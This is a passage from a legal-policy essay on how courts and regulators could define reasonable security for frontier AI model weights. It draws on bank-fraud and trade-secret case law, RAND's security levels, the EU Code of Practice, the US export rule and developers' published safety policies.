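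This avoids most of the obstacles in data-breach suits, because the customer has plainly lost money and the statute specifies who bears the loss. The statute also makes commercial reasonableness a question for the judge and lists what the judge should consider: the customer's wishes and circumstances, the alternatives the bank offered, and the procedures that similar banks and customers use.

Two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. In *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, Chief Judge Lynch (2012) ruled against a small Maine bank that held a building contractor's account. In *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank*, Judge Wollman (2014) ruled for a bank whose customer held buyers' money until property sales closed.

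| | Patco | Choice Escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | $588,851 in six payments in May 2009, of which the bank blocked or recovered $243,407 | $440,000 in one payment in March 2010 |
| Login controls | Passwords, recognition of the customer's computer, and challenge questions | Passwords, recognition of the customer's computer, and challenge questions if it was unfamiliar |
| Other controls | A risk score for each payment, and blocking of internet addresses linked to known fraud | Daily transfer limits and approval by a second employee, both of which the customer declined |
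| Usual payments | Weekly payroll, never above $36,635 | No general pattern, from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand |
| Warning signs | Risk scores from 563 to 790, when the customer's usual range was 10 to 214 | None that the court expected the bank to notice |
| Ruling on the procedures | Not commercially reasonable | Commercially reasonable |

Patco's bank had bought a good security system but set it up badly. The system was designed to ask challenge questions, such as the name of a relative, when a payment had a high risk score or exceeded a set amount. In June 2008 the bank lowered that amount from $100,000 to $1, so Patco had to type its answers for every payment. This gave keystroke-recording malware many more chances to capture the answers. It also made the risk score almost useless, because a suspicious payment now triggered the same questions as an ordinary one. The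 thieves answered the questions correctly, and nobody at the bank looked at the scores.

The bank had passwords, device recognition, challenge questions and automated risk scoring, so it might have passed an inspection based on a checklist. Lynch held that the bank's failures "taken as a whole", rather than any single failure, made its procedures unreasonable. The court left open whether Patco, the bank's customer, had responsibilities of its own, and suggested that the parties consider settling.

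In Choice Escrow's case, an employee fell for a fraudulent email that infected the employee's computer with a virus. The virus gave the thief a password and let the thief imitate the computer. The bank had offered dual control, in which a second employee logs in separately to approve each payment. This would probably have stopped the theft, but Choice had declined it in writing when it opened the account. Four months before the theft, Choice forwarded the bank a warning about this kind of fraud and asked whether it could limit foreign transfers. The bank said it could not and recommended dual control again. Choice declined again because one member of staff was often alone in the office.

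Wollman pointed out that the second employee could wait until later in the day to approve a payment. He also rejected Choice's argument that a person at the bank should review every payment for irregularities. The bank had about 400,000 checking accounts, and an executive testified that checking each transfer would not be feasible. The court also let the bank seek its legal fees from Choice.

The different results make sense if the courts were asking who could easily have prevented the theft. Patco's bank already had risk scores showing that something was wrong, and a phone call might have stopped most of the payments. In the other case, the customer had twice turned down a simple precaution. This reasoning would not fully apply to model weights, because the people a stolen model might harm never get to choose or refuse the developer's security.

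These decisions undermine the Pennsylvania trial judge's view that courts cannot develop standards of care for data, because the courts did so using a short list of considerations, published guidance and evidence about other banks. But Bernstein Shur (2014), the law firm that represented Patco, noted that there were few reported decisions and that Choice Escrow's was one of only two from federal appeal courts. Some disputes are settled privately. The security news site Krebs on Security reported in 2012 that a Californian escrow firm had sued its bank after losing nearly $400,000 and had obtained a settlement covering the loss and its legal fees.

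### A dispute over the word "mechanism"

A dispute can still reach court when the law names the required measure in advance. The University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center lost two unencrypted USB drives in 2012 and 2013, and a thief took an unencrypted laptop. The devices held health information about roughly 34,000 people, according to a summary by the legal research service Midpage. Federal rules on health data include a provision on encryption, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) fined the hospital $4,348,000.

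Judge Oldham (2021), writing for the Fifth Circuit, threw out the whole penalty as "arbitrary, capricious, and contrary to law". HHS had conceded that it could not defend a fine above $450,000.

The encryption dispute was about whether the hospital had implemented "a mechanism" for encrypting health information, as the rule requires. The hospital told staff to encrypt confidential data on portable devices and gave them a tool for doing so. The government argued that the hospital had still broken the rule by leaving some devices unencrypted. The court held that the hospital had a mechanism, even though some staff had not used it. The law firm ZwillGen's *Fifth Circuit Narrowly Interprets HIPAA Encryption and Disclosure Rules* (2021) also describes a narrow reading of a separate rule against disclosing patients' information.

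The court's four grounds for its decision are open to dispute. A commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called one clearly wrong and another right, and said enforcement could continue.

Given this ruling, a law requiring "a mechanism to encrypt model weights" might let a developer comply by buying encryption software and telling staff to use it, even if an unencrypted copy sits on a researcher's machine. Drafters could close that gap by requiring developers to "encrypt every stored copy of the weights," but then a single forgotten copy would be a violation. Under a reasonableness standard, a judge could consider how careless the developer had been in overlooking the copy.

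### Reasonable measures to keep a secret

Trade secret law already applies a test of reasonable security to secret model weights. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 and similar state laws, information can be a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. A developer that sues a departing employee under these laws for copying weights must therefore prove that it took reasonable measures to protect them.

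Two decisions under Minnesota's trade secret law show roughly how much protection courts have required. In *Surgidev Corp. v. Eye Technology* (1987), the Eighth Circuit accepted the precautions of a company that made lens implants for eyes. The company had its employees sign confidentiality agreements, restricted visitors, locked up its customer information and shared it only with staff who needed it. In *Electro-Craft Corp. v. Controlled Motion* (1983), the Minnesota Supreme Court ruled against a maker of electric motors. Its main plant had seven unlocked entrances without warning signs, and it threw old drawings away intact. The court cared even more that the company had never clearly told its employees which information was secret.

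Neither company needed defences anywhere near strong enough to stop an intelligence service. The Fifth Circuit had taken the same view in *E.I. duPont deNemours & Co. v. Christopher* (1970), after photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant to record its layout. It held that the company did not have to put a roof over the site to protect its secret process. The judges thought it unfair to make an owner spend enormous sums to stop someone else's misconduct.

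By these standards, a court could find the developer's measures in the invented theft reasonable despite the missing hardware key, if the contractor and all 400 staff members had signed confidentiality agreements and knew that the weights were secret. The developer could then sue the thief, provided the thief could be identified and was within reach of an American court.

This test protects the owner's claim and creates no duty to the public. A developer whose measures are inadequate loses its trade secret case, but it does not have to improve its security or compensate anyone the stolen model hurts. The precedents could mislead a court applying a weights law, because an owner who takes modest precautions with a secret mostly risks its own money, whereas a developer that does the same with a dangerous model also risks other people's safety.

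### The evidence that courts use

Judges in these cases relied on official guidance, industry custom, the company's own policies, warnings it had received, and expert testimony. These kinds of evidence carry different weight.

Official guidance is especially useful because neither side wrote it for the lawsuit. In both bank cases, the main document was a 2005 paper by the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a group of federal banking regulators. It said a password alone was inadequate for high-risk transactions and recommended multi-factor login, layers of security or other suitable controls. Wollman called it the court's "primary authority", and both parties in that case accepted its standards.

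Following the guidance was not enough by itself. According to Day Pitney's *Court Rules Bank's Security Procedures Were Not Commercially Reasonable* (2012), the authentication technology at Patco's bank fully complied, but the bank lost because of how it used that technology. In the other case, Wollman accepted that multi-factor login alone might no longer have been adequate by 2010, because criminals could by then imitate a customer's computer. That bank won partly because it also offered dual control, which went beyond the guidance. Under the 2005 paper, banks were already supposed to adjust their security as technology and threats changed.

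Evidence of custom is most persuasive when it concerns close peers. Patco's expert testified that all her other clients with the same security product also reviewed suspicious payments by hand or used another extra safeguard. Many community banks in New England, and the company that owned Patco's bank, gave business customers tokens that generated one-time passwords. Choice Escrow had no comparable evidence. Its opponent called an executive with 30 years' experience, who said that once a payment had passed the security checks, bank employees normally sent it on without reviewing it again.

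A company's own documents and policies can help or hurt it. The cancer centre's encryption policy helped it show that it had a mechanism for encryption. Patco's bank had classified its online banking as high risk, which made it harder to justify ignoring high risk scores. The bank also began reviewing suspicious payments by hand within months of the theft, and Lynch cited this as a sign that the change would not have been difficult. American evidence rules generally prevent a party from using later improvements to prove negligence, but allow their use to prove that a disputed precaution was feasible.

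Earlier warnings raise *P* in Hand's formula, the probability of harm that a reasonable company should have had in mind. The company that supplied security software to Patco's bank had warned in 2005 that challenge questions were less secure than other methods and suitable only in the short term. By May 2009 the bank had also received notices about keystroke-recording malware and had suffered at least two similar frauds. Repeated break-ins counted against Wyndham in much the same way. In Choice Escrow's case, the warning that mattered was the one the company had forwarded to its own bank.

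Expert witnesses have to tell the judge more than that a precaution would have helped. Choice Escrow's expert wrote that reviewing each payment "could be a very effective aid" against fraud. But he did not say that the bank was unreasonable to do without it, and he admitted that dual control could be reasonable in the circumstances. In LabMD's case, the Eleventh Circuit worried that a judge might have to choose between two equally qualified experts with no other basis for deciding. In the bank cases, the judges could check the experts' opinions against the regulators' paper and the practices of other banks.

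## What would a list of required controls for model weights contain?

The closest equivalent to the banking regulators' paper for model weights is RAND's 2024 report, which sets out a scale of security levels with example measures for each. The European Union has since published a list of measures in a voluntary code, and the US government has twice tried to make such measures binding on some companies.

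### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped its 38 attack routes into nine categories, which Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises. One is running unauthorised code, for example by exploiting a software flaw the developer has not yet patched. Another is using existing login details, as the intruder did in the invented theft. Others include physical break-ins, tampering with equipment on its way to the developer, and recruiting staff. A list of controls has to deal with all of these, because a hardware key stops someone with a stolen password but not a bribed engineer.

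Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to one of RAND's five classes of attacker.

| Level | Attack that the developer can probably stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
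| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading state hacking agency | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion |

The highest level, SL5, is defined by a weaker assurance than the other levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such operations.

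The levels describe results, so a law that required developers to reach SL3 would be an outcome-based requirement. Compliance would be hard to inspect, because a developer whose weights haven't been stolen may never have faced a criminal syndicate. RAND's example measures are easier to inspect, and they would become enumerated controls if a legislature copied them into a statute. But a developer could then have every control in place and still have its weights stolen by the attacker the controls were meant to stop.

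RAND recommended that frontier developers urgently adopt several measures, most of which it judged feasible within about a year. These included keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, hardening the interfaces to them, running a programme against insider threats, and hiring outsiders to attack the system as a real adversary would. Most of these measures would help against SL3 attackers. For SL5, RAND also wanted physical limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights, completely isolated networks for training and research, and the hardware mentioned earlier, which would answer queries without exposing the weights.

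In July 2026 RAND extended the scale to the techniques behind models. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal those techniques and proposed five cumulative levels of protection. RAND calls this newer framework "intentionally descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning it describes what resisting a given attacker would take, but not which attacker an organisation should prepare for. A legislature that borrowed either scale would have to make that choice itself.

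### How the main controls work

Most of the proposed controls either reduce the number of ways to reach the weights or slow a thief down enough for someone to notice.

Researchers copy weights to run experiments, engineers copy them to the servers that handle customer requests, and backup systems copy them automatically. Each copy needs its own protection, so the developer keeps as few as it can. It also records where they are, because it cannot encrypt, monitor or delete a copy it does not know about.

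Restricting read access matters more than it may seem to. Suppose that each account able to read the weights has a 0.1 percent chance of falling into an attacker's hands in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With *n* accounts, the chance that an attacker gets at least one is

1 − 0.999^*n*.

This is about 33 percent for the 400 staff accounts in the invented theft. If the developer had cut the number of accounts to 20, it would be about 2 percent. Most staff who work with a model don't need to read the file, because they can send queries to a service that reads it for them.

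A two-person rule would require a second person to approve any export of the weights, a form of the dual control that Choice Escrow declined. On the same assumptions, an attacker has about a 0.02 percent chance of getting two of the 20 accounts in a year. That figure is too low, because a criminal who has fooled one member of a team will often fool another, and an intruder who controls the approval system doesn't need either account. The rule would still have stopped an intruder who had only the contractor's login, provided that the system enforced it rather than relying on staff to follow it.

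Limits on the rate of outbound transfer slow theft because the weights are a large file. At 20 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections, a two-terabyte file takes a little over nine days to copy, about as long as the invented developer took to notice. At one megabit per second, copying takes about six months, and the intruder would have only 5 percent of the file after nine days. The slower limit gives the developer more time to detect the theft, but only if it covers every route out of the building, including hard disks carried out by hand.

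Encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can run the model. Hardware-protected computation, usually called confidential computing, is meant to protect the weights while they are in use. The processor sets aside an area of memory that even the machine's administrator can't read. Before it receives the decryption key, the machine must produce a signed statement, called an attestation, showing that it is running approved software. An intruder who takes over the rest of the machine should then find only encrypted data.

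The least technical of these controls is screening, in which the developer checks the background of anyone who will have access and repeats or extends the checks for the most sensitive jobs. Screening can reveal a false identity or an existing tie to a foreign government, but not a bribe offered after the check, so RAND and later texts combine it with continuing programmes to detect insider threats.

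A developer could start on most of these controls now. Registers of copies, multi-factor login, approval rules, background checks and transfer limits all use familiar technology, though each slows down researchers who are used to moving models freely. Confidential computing is available but incomplete, and the isolated networks and special hardware for SL5 would take years to put in place.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

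The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the AI Act's phrase "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" much more specific. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission's AI Office published it in July 2025.

A company that signs this chapter first sets a "Security Goal", which states the attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders, and the company must take account of its models' current and expected capabilities. These attackers resemble those at RAND's SL3, but the Code does not specify their budget or skill, so two signatories could both promise to stop criminals while assuming very different budgets and skills.

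The signatory then chooses measures to meet its goal. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, groups them under fixing exploitable flaws, keeping intruders off the network, protecting unreleased model parameters (the Code's term for weights) and guarding against insiders. An appendix gives the details. Among other things, a signatory is to:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights
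- restrict copying, with an alert if somebody copies weights to a device that the company does not manage
- encrypt weights in transit and in storage, with at least 256-bit security
- authorise only the people and software that need access, require multi-factor login, and review the permissions at least every six months
- harden the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting their output rate
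- check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who could reach the weights

The appendix also includes confidential computing, but only "as appropriate", which is sensible given the state of the hardware.

A signatory may depart from a listed measure if its alternative achieves the same objective. This is workable because the Code pairs measures with objectives. The objective of the register, for example, is that the company can account for every copy. A company whose weights can be decrypted on only ten known machines might argue that it has achieved this without tracking the encrypted copies. An auditor would have to judge the argument, but would know which objective to judge it against. By contrast, the FTC's Safeguards Rule lets a firm's own security chief approve substitutes for encryption and multi-factor login.

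The Code's opening principles also recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced technique can conclusively rule out the risk. Few companies could prove that they had conclusively ruled out theft, so this exception would rarely apply. Like the feasibility clause in Massachusetts, the principle could make the duty stricter as technology improves, without an amendment.

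The security commitment lasts until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. It does not cover a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A provider's commitment could therefore end as soon as a competitor released a better model for download. But the exemption depends on comparing capabilities, and a model may be worse than a public one at most tasks and better at a dangerous one.

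Signing the Code is voluntary. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) describes the Code as a tool that helps providers demonstrate compliance with the Act. According to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a signatory gets a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than it would by demonstrating compliance in other ways. A provider that does not sign need not follow the Code's list, but it must still have adequate security and show the Commission in some other way that it does.

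CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that this chapter of the Code might shape expectations outside Europe as a minimum standard of practice. An American court looking for guidance that neither party had written could reasonably give the chapter some weight.

### The newest specifications

The most ambitious list comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group of about 100 people includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and companies that run data centres. The task force wants frontier AI facilities to be able to resist attacks by the most capable states by 2028 or 2029.

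The SL5 Task Force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and updated it in June. It contains 43 controls in ten families, and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead. Adding shielding to a finished data centre or replacing every chip in it is much harder than changing a password policy. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such standards need to be updateable and to take account of productivity, so a statute that froze the 2026 text would defeat part of the standard's purpose.

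Some of the necessary technology does not exist as a commercial product. The SL5 Task Force reports that the memory isolation and code checks on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area in a separate general-purpose processor, so the AI chip can't enforce them alone. Vendors' security claims also exclude physical attacks, although a state might well get an agent into the building. Current designs can't prevent "composition attacks", in which a thief combines individually permitted operations into one that leaks the weights. In 2024, researchers described a design that doesn't require trusting the general-purpose processor. A law could fund work on such designs or set a future deadline, but no one could meet an immediate requirement.

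NIST, the American standards agency, is moving more slowly. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers computer systems in general, and the agency is writing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a standard baseline. The SL5 standard is also an overlay on SP 800-53.

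NIST proposed five overlays in August 2025. Four are for organisations that use or adapt AI systems, and the fifth is for developers. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the developer overlay could connect the general catalogue to two AI documents, one on secure software development and one, still a draft, on managing the misuse of powerful models. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025), the developer overlay was still only a proposed use case in October 2026. (The project changed its name that month, after an executive order told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".)

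The latest document NIST lists is an annotated outline from January 2026 for organisations that use predictive AI. NIST (2026) assumes that these systems have "moderate impact", the middle of three federal ratings for how much harm a security failure would do. That rating may suit a sales-forecasting model, but it would be a poor starting point for a frontier model. The overlays are also optional, and NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as apply to them. A legislature could cite the developer overlay once it exists, but would need to say which parts are compulsory.

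### The export rule

The US government had already written some weight controls into law. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued a rule on the international spread of advanced AI chips and models, usually called the AI diffusion rule. It let approved companies receive large numbers of chips at their data centres if they met a set of conditions, which appear in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. For the weights of certain advanced closed models, the company had to:

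- store them on dedicated devices that no other organisation used
- review every interface that could reach them, directly or indirectly, and decide what rate of output its legitimate purpose required
- monitor each interface's output and prevent it from exceeding that rate
- allow access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", if the weights could leave through the interface within six months

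An API is an interface that lets one program make predefined requests of another, such as sending a question to a model and receiving the answer.

The six-month test is cleverly drafted because it replaces a vague worry with a calculation. For the two-terabyte model above, the threshold is about one megabit per second. An engineer's direct connection to the store would easily exceed that. A popular chatbot would too, since one megabit per second is roughly 30,000 tokens of text per second, enough for about 600 people receiving 50 tokens per second each. The rule allowed such a service but required the developer to make sure that it could return only answers, and to secure it against attempts to extract the model.

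But the company decided how much output each interface legitimately needed, so it could set a high figure. The calculation also depends on whether the thief can compress the file. If compression halves the file's size, the threshold falls to half a megabit per second, and the rule did not specify whether to use the original or compressed size.

Other conditions covered the building and the staff. Data centres needed either a roving guard patrol around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response, and the server area could not have windows. The company had to screen anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China and certain other countries. People who had worked for a private company from those countries faced extra checks but were not automatically excluded.

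The conditions also required compliance with whole documents. Data centres had to meet the NIST catalogue at a level consistent with FedRAMP High, the strictest baseline in the federal programme for approving cloud services, plus nine extra controls. One of the nine restricts who can install software, much like the order that the Eleventh Circuit suggested it would have enforced against LabMD. Companies also had to follow "all best practices" in an information sheet on AI security from the National Security Agency (NSA). Turning advice into law is quick, but auditors must then work out what counts as full compliance with a recommendation.

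An accredited outside assessor had to attest every year that a data centre met the NIST requirements. Coalfire, which sells such assessments, offered in *The Framework for AI Diffusion* to check the other cyber, physical and supply-chain conditions too. The rule did not require an outside assessor to test the output limits, the dedicated devices or the staff screening, though BIS could inspect those itself and revoke a company's approval. The controls most specific to weights therefore had the least regular outside checks.

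In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, but the announcement did not itself repeal the rule. The law firm Pillsbury reported that the Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, treated the rescission as only planned because the department had not begun the steps needed to carry it out. The security conditions were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026. In mid-November 2026, BIS released a new rule that formally rescinds the diffusion rule. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the new rule was expected to take effect on publication on 19 November.

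The deadline for meeting the conditions on baseline security, AI-specific security and staff was 15 January 2026, but BIS stopped enforcing the rule eight months earlier. BIS probably never tested a data centre against these conditions, so they are useful as examples of drafting but provide no evidence about how well such controls work.

### Section 1513

The annual defence law that Congress passed in December 2025 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI systems that the department acquires (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). It expressly covers model weights, source code, training data and the methods used to develop a system. The secretary must then change the department's procurement rules to require contractors to follow the framework.

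Section 1513 lists the subjects that the framework must cover and leaves the department to choose the controls. The subjects include insider threats, supply chains, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The framework's requirements must be proportional to the danger if somebody steals or tampers with the technology. The strictest tier must give protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems", the government's term for systems such as those used in intelligence work and military command. That is a demanding comparison, although "similar" is open to interpretation.

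But under the same section, the department must also tailor its requirements narrowly to each contractor's work and weigh the benefits of security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A contractor could object that two-person approval delays research, and the department would have to consider this when writing the rules.

Only companies with a defence contract or agreement have to comply, and only for systems the department acquires. It may be hard to tell which systems count as acquired. If the department buys a copy of a model to run on its own machines, the weights are plainly part of what it acquired. But if it pays for access to a model on the developer's servers, the developer might argue that it sold a service, not a system. The section's references to hosting and storage suggest that Congress wanted to cover this case too.

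The department must build on existing frameworks to the extent feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its scheme for checking contractors' security. CMMC concerns regulated government information that contractors hold, whereas most frontier weights belong to the contractor. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026), CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 defence law and took until autumn 2025 to finalise. Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework and required only a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026.

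The department does not appear to have published a framework or a procurement rule under the section yet. The future of CMMC, on which the framework is to be built, has also become less certain. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, cites a memorandum of 13 July suspending the move to CMMC's second phase, which was to require many more contractors to obtain outside certification. Contracts could still require weight security without that phase, but might then rely on contractors' own assessments.

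### What an auditor could test

The texts leave different things to judgement, and this affects what an auditor would do.

| Text | What is fixed | What depends on judgement | How an auditor would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's levels | The class of attacker at each level | Whether the measures would really stop that attacker | Compare the developer with the example measures, then attempt a simulated attack |
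| EU Code | A list of measures and their objectives | The Security Goal, and whether an alternative achieves the objective | Check each measure, and ask for evidence that any substitute works |
| SL5 standard | 43 controls adapted from NIST's catalogue | Whether they could defeat a top-priority state operation | Inspect designs, buildings and hardware before the developer relies on them |
| Diffusion rule | Dedicated devices, a six-month extraction test, NIST controls | The legitimate output rate, and what following "all best practices" means | Inspect devices, recalculate extraction times and try to exceed the limits |
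| Section 1513 | The subjects and the protection expected in the top tier | The controls themselves, and their cost in slower development | Nothing to test until the department writes the requirements |

An auditor can test the fixed items as well as read the policy. To test two-person approval, the auditor can ask an authorised employee to try exporting a harmless test file without a colleague's agreement. To test an outbound limit, the auditor can send a few hundred gigabytes of random data from the store towards the internet, then record how much gets through and how long it takes anyone to respond. Both tests check what the system does in practice, which is where Patco's bank failed even though it had bought suitable technology.

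A register of copies is harder to verify because the most important copies to find are those it omits. The auditor would have to search machines that are not on the list, perhaps by looking for very large files or for traces of them in backup and transfer logs. That search could still miss an encrypted copy with an innocuous file name. A law that requires "a register of all copies" should therefore specify how thoroughly and how often the developer must search, so that the register doesn't list only copies that were already known.

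## What would "reasonable" security demand of a frontier AI developer?

A developer under a general duty of reasonable security would have no official list of required controls to give its auditor. If someone stole its weights, a court would look for the kinds of evidence judges used in the bank cases: earlier decisions, known attacks, official guidance and the practices of comparable companies. All of these are scarce for model weights, so the court would probably have to rely more than usual on weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent.

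### What a court could draw on

No court appears to have decided whether a developer protected its weights reasonably. The nearest decisions concern bank transfers, trade secrets and customers' data.

The record of thefts doesn't help much either. The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models seem to have started with people who had received the weights legitimately. Nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that an outsider broke into a frontier developer's systems and took its weights. The developers' security may work, or capable attackers may not have tried hard. A theft may also have gone unnoticed, or the developer may have kept quiet, since the state framework laws don't require a report of stolen weights unless the theft leads to death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules under which any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety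 incident. Without reports of these thefts, a judge can't estimate how common they are, the way a judge could for online bank fraud by 2009.

There is more guidance than two years ago, but none of it comes from an American regulator with authority over developers. NIST's overlay for developers is still a proposal. A judge could use RAND's 2024 report or the EU's Code of Practice, since neither party would have written them for the lawsuit. But both documents leave open which attackers a particular developer must be able to stop, and the parties would probably disagree most about that.

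A negligence claim can fail for lack of evidence about an industry's normal security practice. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a working group of an American legal research institute, describes a claim that a company brought against its service provider after a breach. The Eleventh Circuit rejected the claim in 2016 because the company had not shown what security the provider's industry ordinarily used. Someone suing an AI developer would face the same problem, so they would need to know what other developers do.

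### What developers have published

In October 2024 Anthropic listed the security measures it planned for its more dangerous models and said that many were already in place. The list is still on the page where Anthropic (2026) records changes to its policy. Employees would have to use a hardware key, give a reason and get another employee's approval to gain temporary access to weights. Researchers would get tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as bait for intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. It called these descriptions non-binding.

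In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards into effect. It said the security measures protected model weights against non-state attackers. These measures included limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people, and control over the software on employees' machines.

The same month, Anthropic narrowed the standard. It had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The company explained in the policy's changelog that its main concern about biological weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, than through theft. It added that only a few employees might be capable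 of stealing a model. That argument is weaker if the thief publishes the weights, because one disloyal employee could then give everyone an unguarded model.

A larger change followed in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the earlier policy consisted of if-then commitments: if a model passed a capability threshold, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, including against theft. In the 2025 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

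The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. One threshold covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. For these models, Anthropic says the industry would probably need security roughly at SL4, which can probably stop a routine operation by a leading state agency. The company itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of these models. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

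The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their safety commitments in the past two years. It does not describe any changes to weight security, so it is of little use as evidence on that subject.

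Anthropic still has security goals, but it calls them public goals, not hard commitments. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic (2026) aimed to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. It had also built a small prototype of how its work would run under extreme security, including isolated networks, but had given little attention to the matching physical controls. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows that the company moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on the more general improvements. That may well have been the right choice, but Anthropic also thinks it plausible that its models could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before the deadline for those improvements. At that point, Anthropic itself again recommends roughly SL4 for the industry.

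Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework required stronger security controls for models with "High" capability. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI announced the change and remained more protective than the rival.

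### Custom in a very small industry

These documents could help either side in a lawsuit, but they do little to establish an industry custom. The Sedona Conference counts a practice as custom if the industry generally follows it and it is well known enough that a company can fairly be expected to know about it.

Both conditions are hard to apply to weight security. If four companies train comparable models and one is the defendant, it can be compared with only three others, and a change at one of them could turn a majority practice into a minority one. Developers also keep many of their security practices secret. A plaintiff might subpoena the rivals' internal documents and prove that all three used the same control, but if none of them had disclosed it, the defendant could argue that it had no way of knowing.

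Published frameworks reduce this problem. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, explains that California's SB 53 is meant partly to produce evidence for later policy. A court could also use these disclosures, but that possibility gives a cautious lawyer one more reason to keep strong practices out of the framework.

If a plaintiff can prove a custom, it is powerful evidence. Under the Sedona Conference's approach, a company that lacks a customary control must justify the omission. It can do so in any of four ways:

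- by showing that the custom is unwise
- by showing that its own operations pose different or less serious risks
- by showing that it uses an alternative that works at least as well
- by showing that the control would cost at least as much as it is worth

Following custom gives a defendant less protection because, as Judge Hand said in the tugboat case *The T.J. Hooper*, a whole industry may lag behind. This limit matters a great deal for weights, because a few developers racing each other could easily all settle on weak security. A developer might defend its failure to guard against sophisticated insiders by noting that Anthropic's standard excluded them too. A court could accept that standard as evidence of what careful companies thought practical in 2025 and still find the omission unreasonable. Anthropic also recommends more for all developers than it promises to do alone, which makes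 it harder to treat the industry's current practice as sufficient.

The developer in the invented theft didn't require a hardware key for its contractor's account. Anthropic's 2024 list describes only one company's plans, so it isn't enough to prove a custom of using hardware keys. But a single competitor's example was enough in the tugboat case. Even if a court never found a custom, the list could be useful evidence because it would show that a competitor considered the control practical and that the developer could have read about it before the theft.

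A practice can also spread because companies promise to copy each other. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if it has strong evidence that the measure is much better than its own and would cost it no more. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals with weaker safeguards could have had the opposite effect. Over time, customary practice might become stronger or weaker depending on which company moves first.

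### The Sedona Conference's test

When custom gives no clear answer, a court can compare costs and benefits directly. The Sedona Conference proposed a more exact version of Hand's formula from the barge case, *Carroll Towing*. A company's security is unreasonable if it leaves out a control for which

*B*₂ − *B*₁ < (*P* × *H*)₁ − (*P* × *H*)₂.

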